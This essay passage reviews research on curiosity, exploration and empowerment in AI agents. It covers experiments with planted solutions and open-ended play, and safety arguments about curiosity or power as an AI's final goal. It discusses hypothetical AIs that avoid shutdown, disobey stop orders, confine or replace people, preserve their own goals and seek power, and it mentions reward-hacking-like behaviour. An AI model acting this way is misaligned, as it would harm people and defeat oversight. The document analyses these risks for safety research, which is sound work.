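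Another objection is that agents with tools already interact with an environment, for example by running commands and reading the results. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that an agent can do this without getting better at predicting its environment. The last objection is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. They reply that it usually does so between tasks, too late to help the agent decide what to do next, though they acknowledge that continual learning and meta-reinforcement learning partly overcome this limitation.

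Their strongest conclusions are about systems whose parts anyone can inspect. A neural network might also predict, learn and choose informative actions internally, without a separate component for each. In such cases, they conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, and they propose behavioural tests. For instance, a tester could offer an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one.

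### Agents that ignore the answer

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use helpful information that they did not expect to find. For three benchmarks, they planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems), the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email, it was a command described on its help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

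| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A trained on command-line tasks. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b almost never used the planted command, so its success rate rose only from 40.5% to 43.1%. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the planted solution more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

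Several changes affected how often agents used what they found:

- **Tools.** Giving gpt-oss-120b a file editor as well as a command line raised its success on SWE-Bench from 46.9% to 50.9%, but it used the planted solution in only 11.3% of runs instead of 17.4%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around.
- **Reasoning.** On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it came across when set to reason briefly and 46% when set to reason at length. On AppWorld, longer reasoning made almost no difference.
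- **Prompts.** With an instruction to explore first, the agent used the solution in 29% of Terminal-Bench runs. Adding an instruction to be curious raised this to only 30%, while telling the agent to investigate every file it found raised it to 37%. The last prompt also gave the best results on the original tasks.
- **Training data.** A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved more of the original AppWorld tasks in one attempt than a model trained on a broader range of tasks, by 44% to 35%. Given ten attempts, the broader model did slightly better. With solutions planted, it used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 42% of tasks, compared with 27% for the narrower model.

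Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look only for what they expect. The environment rarely contradicts the expert's plan in the expert demonstrations that models learn from. The researchers tried three kinds of training meant to correct this, including removing files partway through a task and putting them back, but none made agents more likely to use the solutions.

They call the missing ability "environmental curiosity" and define it as recognising and investigating observations that are unexpected but relevant. This is a skill rather than a drive. Even an agent whose only goal was to finish its task would have a strong reason to open a file called "solution", so ignoring the file is as much a failure of instrumental exploration as of curiosity. The results therefore count against Soares's picture of a machine that investigates whatever might help it, at least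 as a description of these models.

### Incurious or unwilling to cheat?

An agent might also avoid using the solution because that would be cheating. Many users would want an agent to do the work itself, and a model trained to behave well might have learned not to use leaked answers.

Engländer and colleagues looked for deliberate avoidance in cases where agents came across a solution and did not use it. They had GLM-4.7 sort these cases into five categories based on what the agents wrote afterward. It classified none as suspicion of a trap and between 0.2% and 4.9% as a stated preference for the agent's own approach. No category covered avoiding the solution because using it would be dishonest, so such cases could have been counted among those in which the agent mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. That category contained 45% of the cases for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench.

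Other results suggest that reluctance to cheat was not the main cause. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the agents that ignored a solution never mentioned it in their reasoning. On Terminal-Bench, giving the solution file the innocent name "README.md" made almost no difference, with 37.5% of agents opening it compared with 37.1% for "solution.sh". When a message prompted agents to consider whether anything they had just seen was relevant, they used the solution in 53% of runs instead of 37%. When the task told them to run the file, they did so 95% of the time, but this shows only that they could use it, since an honest agent would also follow that instruction.

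Inattention therefore explains most of the results on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, while reluctance may have played some part on Terminal-Bench. Researchers could separate the two explanations more clearly by planting information that is obviously legitimate to use, such as a colleague's note that a particular function is broken. Testing the strongest commercial models, which Engländer and colleagues did not include, would also help.

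### A free choice of potions

The agents in Engländer and colleagues' tests already had a task. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines which goals models choose for themselves. It compares five models, each run 50 times, with 175 people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

The player is an apprentice alchemist who can try to make any of six potions. Each requires either two or four ingredients in the right order, and some recipes contain clues to others. On each turn, the player picks a potion, then the ingredients, and sees whether the flask fills. After a short practice, the player gets 144 turns with a free choice of potion, followed by a test on all six. Players don't know the test is coming, and human players get no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

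Molinaro and colleagues measured how varied each player's goals were using entropy, −Σ p · ln p, where p is the share of turns the player spent on each potion. A player who always chose the same potion would score 0, and one who chose all six equally often would score ln 6, or about 1.79.

| Average | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
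| Variety of goals | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| Same potion as last turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Success with chosen potions | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Success in the final test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

People typically worked out one recipe after another and then practised them in rotation. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and repeated it, so it succeeded more often than people during free choice but much less often in the test. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to get a high score. But the instructions did not ask anyone to learn all the potions, and a player who only wants to fill flasks has no reason to try the others. People still learned most of the recipes, as we would expect of players with an intrinsic motivation to learn.

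Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not fit this explanation. In every run, it chose the first potion on the list most often and nearly always failed to make that potion. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human choices, switched potions often but learned little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, spread its choices almost as widely as people did and learned nearly every recipe, so not all language models neglect new goals. Even so, every model's runs differed more from the most similar person than people typically differed from each other.

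The GPT-5 results come from a setting with minimal reasoning. Prompting the model to think step by step raised its test score to 32% but lowered the variety of its goals to 0.04. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the original game through a web browser with medium reasoning and scored 0.30 for variety and 18% in the test. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words left most models' choices much the same, as did telling models to act like the students who had taken part.

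Molinaro and colleagues present their results as a warning to developers who use language models to decide what is interesting, as OMNI does. The warning is reasonable but indirect, because OMNI uses a model to predict which tasks people would find boring, and a model could do that well even if it would keep choosing the same potion itself.

### Games without instructions

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, have risen quickly. A player has to learn by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.50% (as revised in April) when the test was released in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

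This is good evidence that language-model agents can now explore an unfamiliar environment well enough to succeed in it. It also makes results from older models an unreliable guide to what the newest can do. But the scores provide little evidence about drives, because an agent motivated only by winning would still have to find out how each game works. To detect curiosity, a tester could include something that is interesting to learn but useless for winning, and see whether agents use any moves to explore it. The scores also don't separate what an agent learned during the game from what it already knew, or show whether it could still use what it learned after its context was cleared. They therefore don't establish whether agents meet the second, third and fourth of Amayuelas and colleagues' conditions.

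### Thirty hours without a task

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave agents no task. They put agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. It received the message "Begin", and whenever it stopped, a program prompted it to continue. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but the agent kept its own notes and programs. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there.

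The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. One agent noticed that a cube flew unusually high when thrown in mid-jump. It proposed that the cube picked up the thrower's speed, and predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as high as one made from the ground. A test confirmed this. Several agents found the same trick, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed.

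To see whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 otherwise identical agents with blank notes. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, compared with two of the inexperienced ones. In the task of getting objects onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects there and the inexperienced agents 3.5. More than half of the inexperienced agents failed to throw a cube onto it from below, compared with three of the experienced ones. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

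The model's weights never changed, so the difference must have come from the notes. To check this, the researchers edited the notes of three agents. One had discovered that throwing the rock hard produces extra cubes. After the researchers removed this from its notes, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its results on the other tasks stayed the same. Another had wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack cubes by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. A different agent, whose notes they did not edit, never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one during its 30 hours or the later tests. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, an agent that learns through notes can keep a false belief because it never tries the action that would correct it.

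These experiments come close to the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for their fourth condition. In that test, an improvement should survive when the context is cleared but disappear when the notes are deleted as well. The experiments measured success at tasks rather than the accuracy of predictions, but retention through notes is enough in principle to meet the condition. In the experiment with falling throws, the agent also seems to act in order to learn. Whether the agents meet the third condition is still hard to tell, because they have no separate curiosity signal that a tester could switch off.

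The nearest thing to one was a file that described each agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. But five agents that ran without this file and with a shorter prompt showed no clear difference in their range of activities. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 agents did much less, even though they had the file. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents. So the tendency to explore seems to depend more on how developers trained the model than on an instruction to be curious. Training could have produced it by rewarding inquisitive behaviour or by teaching the model to imitate inquisitive people. Cloos and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

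Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents already produce creative work but lack important parts of the process that leads people to it. This distinction is much like the one Soares draws between curious behaviour and the drive behind it.

The comparison with blank notes shows that 30 hours of free activity taught the agents something, but not that they learned more than they would have from 30 hours of well-chosen tasks. The activity also became less varied in at least some runs. In its last 15 hours, the agent that had studied falling throws arranged the same cubes, rock and ring into a different pattern every hour, including a sundial, a star and several constellations. Another agent spent 25 consecutive sessions making pictures, checking its notes each time for a shape it had not yet made. Each picture was new, but only in much the same way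 as another arrangement of OMNI's silverware would be. The hourly reset may have contributed, because nothing the agents built lasted long enough to become part of something larger.

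## The danger of curiosity or empowerment as a final goal

An agent that arranges cubes on a simulated island does no harm, whatever its motivation, but its motivation would matter much more if it were far more capable than people and acted in the real world. If it explored only to help with a task, it would stop when exploring no longer helped, whereas if its final goal were learning or control, it would have a reason to get as much learning or control as possible by whatever means worked best. Training on an intrinsic reward may not produce such a goal, but people who recommend giving an agent one have to consider the consequences.

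### A machine for making progress

Yudkowsky's best-known objection is to compression progress, Schmidhuber's reward for finding shorter descriptions of past observations. An agent with this goal could build a device that encrypts a very simple message, displays the result and then reveals the key. Yudkowsky raised this objection after a talk by Schmidhuber in 2009 and returned to the subject of simple goals in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

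Suppose the message is a million zeros and the key is 256 bits long. Until the key appears, the output looks like noise, and the agent needs about a million bits to record it. Afterwards it needs only the key and a short rule for reproducing the output, so it has saved nearly a million bits. It can then repeat the process with a new key. Schmidhuber designed the reward so that noise would be boring, but this apparent noise becomes compressible each time a key appears.

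In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI with enough of these devices could satisfy its goal thousands or millions of times more often than it could by talking to people. Even if it knew that a person would find this hollow, it would have no reason to stop.

Schmidhuber's formula suggests a partial reply, because it tests the old and new predictors on the same history. After using the device a few times, an agent could learn that each block of noise is a simple message encrypted with the key that follows. A predictor that can use the whole history at once could then decrypt the next block as soon as its key arrives. The predictor itself would not have improved, so the agent would get no reward. But a predictor that processes the history in order can't use a key that comes after the noise. It would have to store each new key as part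 of itself, which would count as progress under the formula.

The loophole therefore depends on how the designer writes the program. Closing it would leave others, such as an endless series of artificial puzzles with slightly different rules. A reward for information gain would make the device much less attractive, since each key contains at most 256 bits. An agent rewarded only for learning the general rules of its world would gain nothing from a randomly chosen key.

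It is unclear how far Schmidhuber meant compression progress to be a goal for powerful machines. Soares and Yudkowsky say he wanted to give superintelligent AIs this single goal, expecting them to value people as producers of science and art. A report in The New Atlantis (2009), written during the talk, describes only a theory of what people find interesting in science, art, music and jokes. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because users will give their machines many different goals and competition will decide which ones spread. That is hard to reconcile with believing that the right formula would keep everyone safe, although he could still think that curious machines would be friendlier than most.

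Soares and Yudkowsky think people make a more general mistake here by considering only the means that would appeal to a person. In their example from biology, Michael Wade and his colleagues bred beetles in the late 1970s under conditions that favoured groups with low population growth. None of the beetles learned to eat less. Some laid fewer eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae. The experiment is good evidence that selection for a harmless-sounding result can produce a gruesome way of achieving it, but we can't infer from it how often an AI's goals would do the same.

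### Agents offered a false world

Yudkowsky's device is part of the world that the agent observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered a device that falsifies the observations themselves. Their "delusion box" lets an agent use any program it chooses to alter the signals from the world before it receives them. They compared four idealised agents, all similar to AIXI.

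| Agent | What it values | What the box offers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | The maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal | The appearance of success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its observations correctly | The same observation every time |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about the world | Nothing of lasting use |

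In the earlier example of the box with the coloured light, a first real look rules out four of the eight patterns. If the agent programs the delusion box to show red every time, it will see red whichever pattern is correct, so it rules out none. The agent might try the delusion box briefly to learn how it works, but after that, the box would only block information from the real world.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker assumes that nothing in the world is truly random, so it would mistake noise for knowledge. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter corrected this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) by using information gain as the goal.

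A knowledge-seeker is therefore harder to fool than the others, and less likely to fool itself, but that does not make it safer for anyone else. An agent that can achieve its goal through illusions might leave the world alone, except to protect itself and its box. Ring and Orseau find that the reward-seeker would act much like an agent whose only goal is survival. But a knowledge-seeker cannot achieve its goal through illusions, so it has to keep investigating the real world, which contains people and the resources they depend on.

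### Would a curious AI keep people around?

*Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a longer version of Yudkowsky's 2011 argument, drew the complaint that nobody seriously thought such simple goals would be enough. In 2023, however, Elon Musk proposed something close to such a goal for his new company, xAI, saying that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which requires deciding whose morality to use.

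Schmidhuber has made similar predictions, and The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) takes its headline from one of them.

The idea is more plausible if the AI wants to keep learning for a long time. It would soon have little left to learn from a rock, whereas people keep inventing things that are new but still learnable, as Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires. Extinction is also irreversible, so such an AI would have a reason to avoid destroying humanity. It would lose every discovery it might later have made by watching people, including answers to questions it had not yet thought of.

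Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI that finds people interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn what it could and move on, much as scientists have built colonies of contented rats and then gone back to less pleasant experiments. Alexander expects it would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations, because simulated people would take fewer resources to study.

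Soares briefly makes a similar point in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. For Musk's argument to work, people would have to remain more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same matter and energy, including new species or other AIs, and not just more interesting than Mars. They would also have to be most informative when they are free and well. An AI could learn some facts about people only if they were free, such as how a free society develops. But a maximally curious AI would also want to learn the facts that don't depend on their freedom.

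Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to train this goal into an AI. Suppose xAI rewarded curious-looking behaviour, and the AI went off to uncover lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Several different goals would explain this:

- It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. An empty solar system would be the easiest to know completely.
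- It might be curious only about things that already exist. It could then forbid people to have children, who would make the world more complicated.
- It might seek complexity in a sense that ranks random noise above people, and replace people with noise.

The last goal is the noisy TV problem on a much larger scale. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post about the same plan, adds that making an AI maximally curious would be about as hard as giving it human values, and would not help people even if it worked.

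Alexander also points out that if an AI follows orders, its owner can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop when an experiment goes wrong. If curiosity is its overriding goal, it has no reason to obey the order to stop. This is a strong argument for establishing obedience before curiosity, although an AI that reliably follows its owner's orders has dangers of its own.

Musk has since broadened the idea. In a November 2025 interview with Nikhil Kamath, he named truth, beauty and curiosity as the most important things for AI. The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 is more conventional. One of its criteria for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. MASK does not measure whether a model is curious or whether its curiosity would protect anyone.

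### Curiosity alongside other values

Few designers would make curiosity an AI's only goal. Steven Byrnes expects them to include it as one goal among several, and he worries that an AI might then satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value.

Someone replied in an online discussion that curiosity could also help, because an AI that had to save a person from a burning house would need to consider every possible way of doing it. Byrnes answered that this assumes the AI is trying to save the person. He imagined himself in the fire with an AI that cares about his welfare but feels torn because it is also curious about what people say and do when they are burning. An AI that only wanted him to live would consider all the options anyway, because doing so would help. He compared this to reading an extremely boring book because he wants a project to succeed, even though curiosity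 would make him put it down.

A small weight on curiosity does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an agent counts each bit it learns as worth 0.001 units of human welfare. It would reject an experiment that does 500 units of harm and yields 1,000 bits, which are worth only 1 unit. But it would run the experiment if it yielded a million bits, which are worth 1,000 units. A more capable agent can find larger experiments. The designer could cap curiosity's total contribution at, say, 10 units, so that no experiment could justify more than 10 units of harm. This assumes that the agent measures harm correctly, which may be the hardest part.

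The AI might also remove the drive itself. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. But the supplement also argues that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By that reasoning, an AI would give up curiosity only if it valued curiosity as a means to other goals. If learning were a final goal, the AI would expect to learn less after the change and so would have a reason to prevent it.

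### Power as a means and as an end

An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would have a reason to acquire more computers, instruments and raw materials. Many other goals would give an AI the same reason to acquire resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a formal version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path ends at A, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose B or C. Its reward depends on where it ends up. Three different rewards can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is at B or C, so the agent does best by going right. If the left path means being switched off and the right path leads to a choice of 99 other outcomes, going right is best in 99% of the assignments.

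Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation as roughly how well it could achieve a wide range of goals from there. They prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, like the one between A and B in the example, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

The theorem doesn't show that a particular AI will seek power, because it is about the number of possible rewards, and designers don't choose rewards at random. They could deliberately put the highest reward at A. The theorem also concerns optimal policies in worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings.

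None of these qualifications helps if the agent's reward is its own empowerment, meaning how much its actions can influence what it later observes. Power is then its final goal. An agent that wants to reach B will give up C when it gets to the junction, and an agent that wants money for a house will eventually spend the money. An agent that seeks only empowerment has no other goal to use its power for, so it would never have a reason to give up power except to get more.

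An agent that maximizes empowerment would also have a direct reason to avoid being switched off, because its empowerment would fall to zero. Salge and colleagues' agents had the same reason to avoid lava. Someone who may interfere at any moment makes the results of the agent's actions less certain, as the slippery floor did in the earlier example, so the agent could gain control by confining that person. Whether it would do so depends on how much the person also helps it.

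Even Cannell calls curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe on their own. He would use them only to get an AI's learning started, not as its final goal. An alternative is to keep the mathematics of empowerment but measure the power of someone other than the AI.

### Rewarding people's empowerment instead

Salge and Polani (2017) proposed this for robots in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, but a program would need definitions of harm and of an order to follow them. Salge and Polani suggest using three quantities instead: the person's empowerment, the person's influence over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. Injuring a person or blocking a doorway can reduce that person's options, so a robot designed to preserve those options would tend to avoid both, even if nobody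 has defined injuries or doorways for it.

Such a robot also doesn't need to know what the person wants. Most assistance methods involve guessing a person's goal from their behaviour, and a bad guess may lead the assistant to help with the wrong thing. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained assistants to increase the influence of a simulated person's actions on the future. They tested the assistants in a grid with obstacles and in a cooperative cooking game.

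*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a programming assistant, which writes the predictable parts of a program but stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study, 18 people preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The study was small, and an assistant that completes a few lines of code has little opportunity to do harm, but the result suggests that the idea can be useful outside a grid.

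Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can bring about, regardless of whether those outcomes are good. Many worthwhile choices reduce it. Someone who has a child or spends their savings on a house gives up other options, and an assistant that valued only the number of options a person has might try to dissuade them or prevent the choice. To avoid this, an assistant would need to recognise when a person wants to use their power rather than keep it.

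Another problem appears when more than one person is involved. Suppose an assistant moves a box out of its user's way and leaves it in front of someone else's door. The user can now reach five places instead of three, which raises their empowerment by 0.74 bits, but the other person's empowerment falls by 2.32 bits because they can reach only one place instead of five. An assistant that counts only its user's empowerment will put the box there every time.

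*When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) reports this effect in simulated grid worlds with two people and an assistant. Assistants trained to empower one person, the user, could significantly reduce the other person's influence and rewards, although they weren't trained to harm anyone. Rewarding the assistant for empowering both people reduced the problem, but the user then received less reward. The results from these small, artificial worlds don't show how often this would happen in a home or hospital, but they do show that an objective that seems safe with one person can fail when a second is present.

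An assistant that maximized the sum of everyone's empowerment wouldn't block the door, since doing so would lower the total by 1.58 bits. But because empowerment is a logarithm, doubling the number of outcomes a person can bring about adds one bit, whether a prisoner goes from two to four or a tycoon goes from a million to two million. The assistant would therefore help the tycoon first if that were easier. A designer could give the prisoner more weight, but would then have to decide whose power matters most, which is much like the question about morality that Musk hoped to avoid by relying on curiosity.

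## The danger of never ceasing to explore and learn

An agent can explore dangerously even if curiosity is not one of its final goals. It will also do so if it has a strong enough guarantee of eventually finding the best way to act, as Inq and BayesExp do. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will eventually destroy itself if it keeps having chances to do so.

### Why the agent must try everything

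The theorem applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that their shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. It also relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the assumption is that, in the real environment, the agent never gets arbitrarily close to earning 1 at every step from then on. It may still earn a 1 infinitely often.

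Suppose a robot keeps passing a cliff, and consider the plan of walking ten steps along the edge, which carries a 1% risk of a fatal fall. The proof goes like this:

1. Assume that the robot tries the plan five times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that a sixth try would lead to the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this world too, so the guarantee covers it.
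3. The robot never makes the sixth try, so it observes the same things in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second world, the robot could have the maximum reward every time it passes the cliff, but it keeps settling for less. Its shortfall never vanishes, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The robot must therefore make the sixth try, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on without end.

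The chance of surviving n tries is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. The robot can avoid an eventual fall only if it stops getting chances to fall, for example because its wheels break or someone builds a fence. So with probability 1, it either falls or loses the ability to fall. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself would have lost much of its ability to act. They compare such an agent to a psychiatric patient who isn't allowed a pen. "Incapacitation" seems too strong a word for a robot behind a fence, and they accept that it doesn't suit a chess program.

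For agents like BayesExp, which are optimal only on average over time, the theorem is slightly weaker. It covers opportunities that keep coming up at a steady rate, but not those that become ever rarer.

The theorem holds for any event, not only the agent's own destruction, so if the robot always remains able to start a fire in the building, it will eventually start one.

The proof applies regardless of why the agent explores. Inq and BayesExp explore to seek information, while Thompson sampling acts on hypotheses drawn at random, but all three try everything. An agent that calculates the value of exploring can avoid this fate, but only by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two levers. One always pays 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of never paying; otherwise, it pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. An agent that values each payment 10% less for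 every step it has to wait should try the second lever at the start. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will never pay rises to about 99%, and another try is no longer worth the 0.5 it would lose. The agent then stops taking the risk, though it may miss the larger payments.

They consider this reasonable behaviour. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something.

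The theorem puts no limit on how long destruction would take, and no practical robot has a guarantee that covers every computable environment. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what any particular curious machine will do. It mainly challenges a common assumption in reinforcement learning, that an agent can get from any situation to any other and so recover from every mistake. Go-Explore could rely on this assumption because it restored saved games. Without saved games, a designer who wants thorough exploration has to decide which things the agent should never try.

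### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. To learn more, it lets a mentor choose its actions for a while. The mentor could be a person, or another agent that is safe but not especially good at the task. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

Mentee uses nearly the same formula as Inq to decide when to ask for help, except that the information gain is what it expects to learn, about both the mentor's habits and the world, by following the mentor. The agent starts with finite uncertainty about both, so it cannot keep learning a substantial amount forever.

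This leads to two guarantees, provided that Mentee's initial hypotheses include the truth and it doesn't become more and more farsighted. The probability of asking for help falls to zero, and Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. The second follows from the first because Mentee stops asking only once it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor, so it would notice if its own plan turned out worse and switch.

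The test took place on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison was uneven because only Mentee could ask the mentor for help, but it does show that a weak mentor can be enough to keep an agent out of traps.

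A simpler method is to let the agent explore and have a supervisor block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the supervisor can recognise the danger in time. But they point out that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise one if an agent proposed it.

Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe overall. It may still walk into a trap while pursuing reward, because it wrongly expects a new place to resemble a familiar one. A further drawback for open-ended learning is that Mentee may never discover anything its mentor wouldn't have tried. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to parents letting a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. But unlike Mentee, children eventually explore without their parents.

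### Creativity and control

A mentor is of less use when the purpose of the search is to find things nobody would have thought of. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe this as a tension between creativity and control. In ordinary machine learning, the designer wants an accurate classifier and rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that might produce something valuable, without specifying what. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can come apart:

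- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, which normally includes not causing harm.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by treating evolution as if it were meant to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution explicitly rewarded survival and reproduction, which encouraged intelligence only very indirectly. The resulting humans pursued things that used to help with reproduction, such as food and sex, but also invented birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think much of what is valuable in human life depends on our not simply maximising reproduction. Safety researchers, however, usually want an AI to keep to the incentives it was given.

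Biology offers evidence for both optimism and pessimism about control. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads caused ecological havoc and didn't affect the pest. These cases suggest it may be easier to shape an agent after the search has produced it than to predict the effects of changing the whole system.

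One research problem Ecoffet and colleagues propose is how to find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. For instance, could novelty search discover many new ways for a robot to move without once crashing it into a wall? A simulated crash is harmless, but testing a bad candidate on a real robot does the damage immediately. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, which seems right given how little anyone had tested.

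Hughes and colleagues connect safety to the definition of open-endedness. If a system's products became too complicated for people to understand, people could no longer oversee it. The system would also stop being open-ended for them, because the definition requires its products to be learnable. Even designers who care only about usefulness therefore have a reason to keep such systems understandable, though an invention that people understand can still be harmful.

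### Why an evaluation goes out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should address the safety of open-ended agents before deploying them. They build on the definition by Hughes and colleagues. Let h(A) be the harm done by a product A, and let M(t) stand for what an observer has learned by time t. The estimated risk is then

R(A, t) = E[h(A) | M(t)],

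and the observer accepts A if this is below some threshold. The difficulty is that accepting today's products doesn't tell the observer much about later ones. Novelty requires that some later product will always be harder to predict from what the observer knows now.

A system can be harder to predict without being more harmful. A program that keeps composing surprising melodies, for example, could be open-ended and safe. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply failures of alignment, and they would allow more freedom in art and games than in medicine or robotics. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two always makes the third worse. They don't prove this, and it is more plausible for systems that are already well designed, since a badly designed one could presumably improve on all three.

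Their basic point about evaluation holds for any agent that keeps changing, whether or not it is fully open-ended. If an agent passes 300 independent safety tests without a failure, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of such tests. This applies only to the version that took the tests, in situations like those in the tests. Three kinds of change can undermine it:

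- **Skills.** An agent may have been harmless on the day of the test only because it couldn't yet do something harmful.
- **Goals.** An agent that sets itself new goals may enter situations that the tests didn't cover.
- **Weights.** Further training may weaken restraints that the agent had learned, just as it can make an agent forget a skill.

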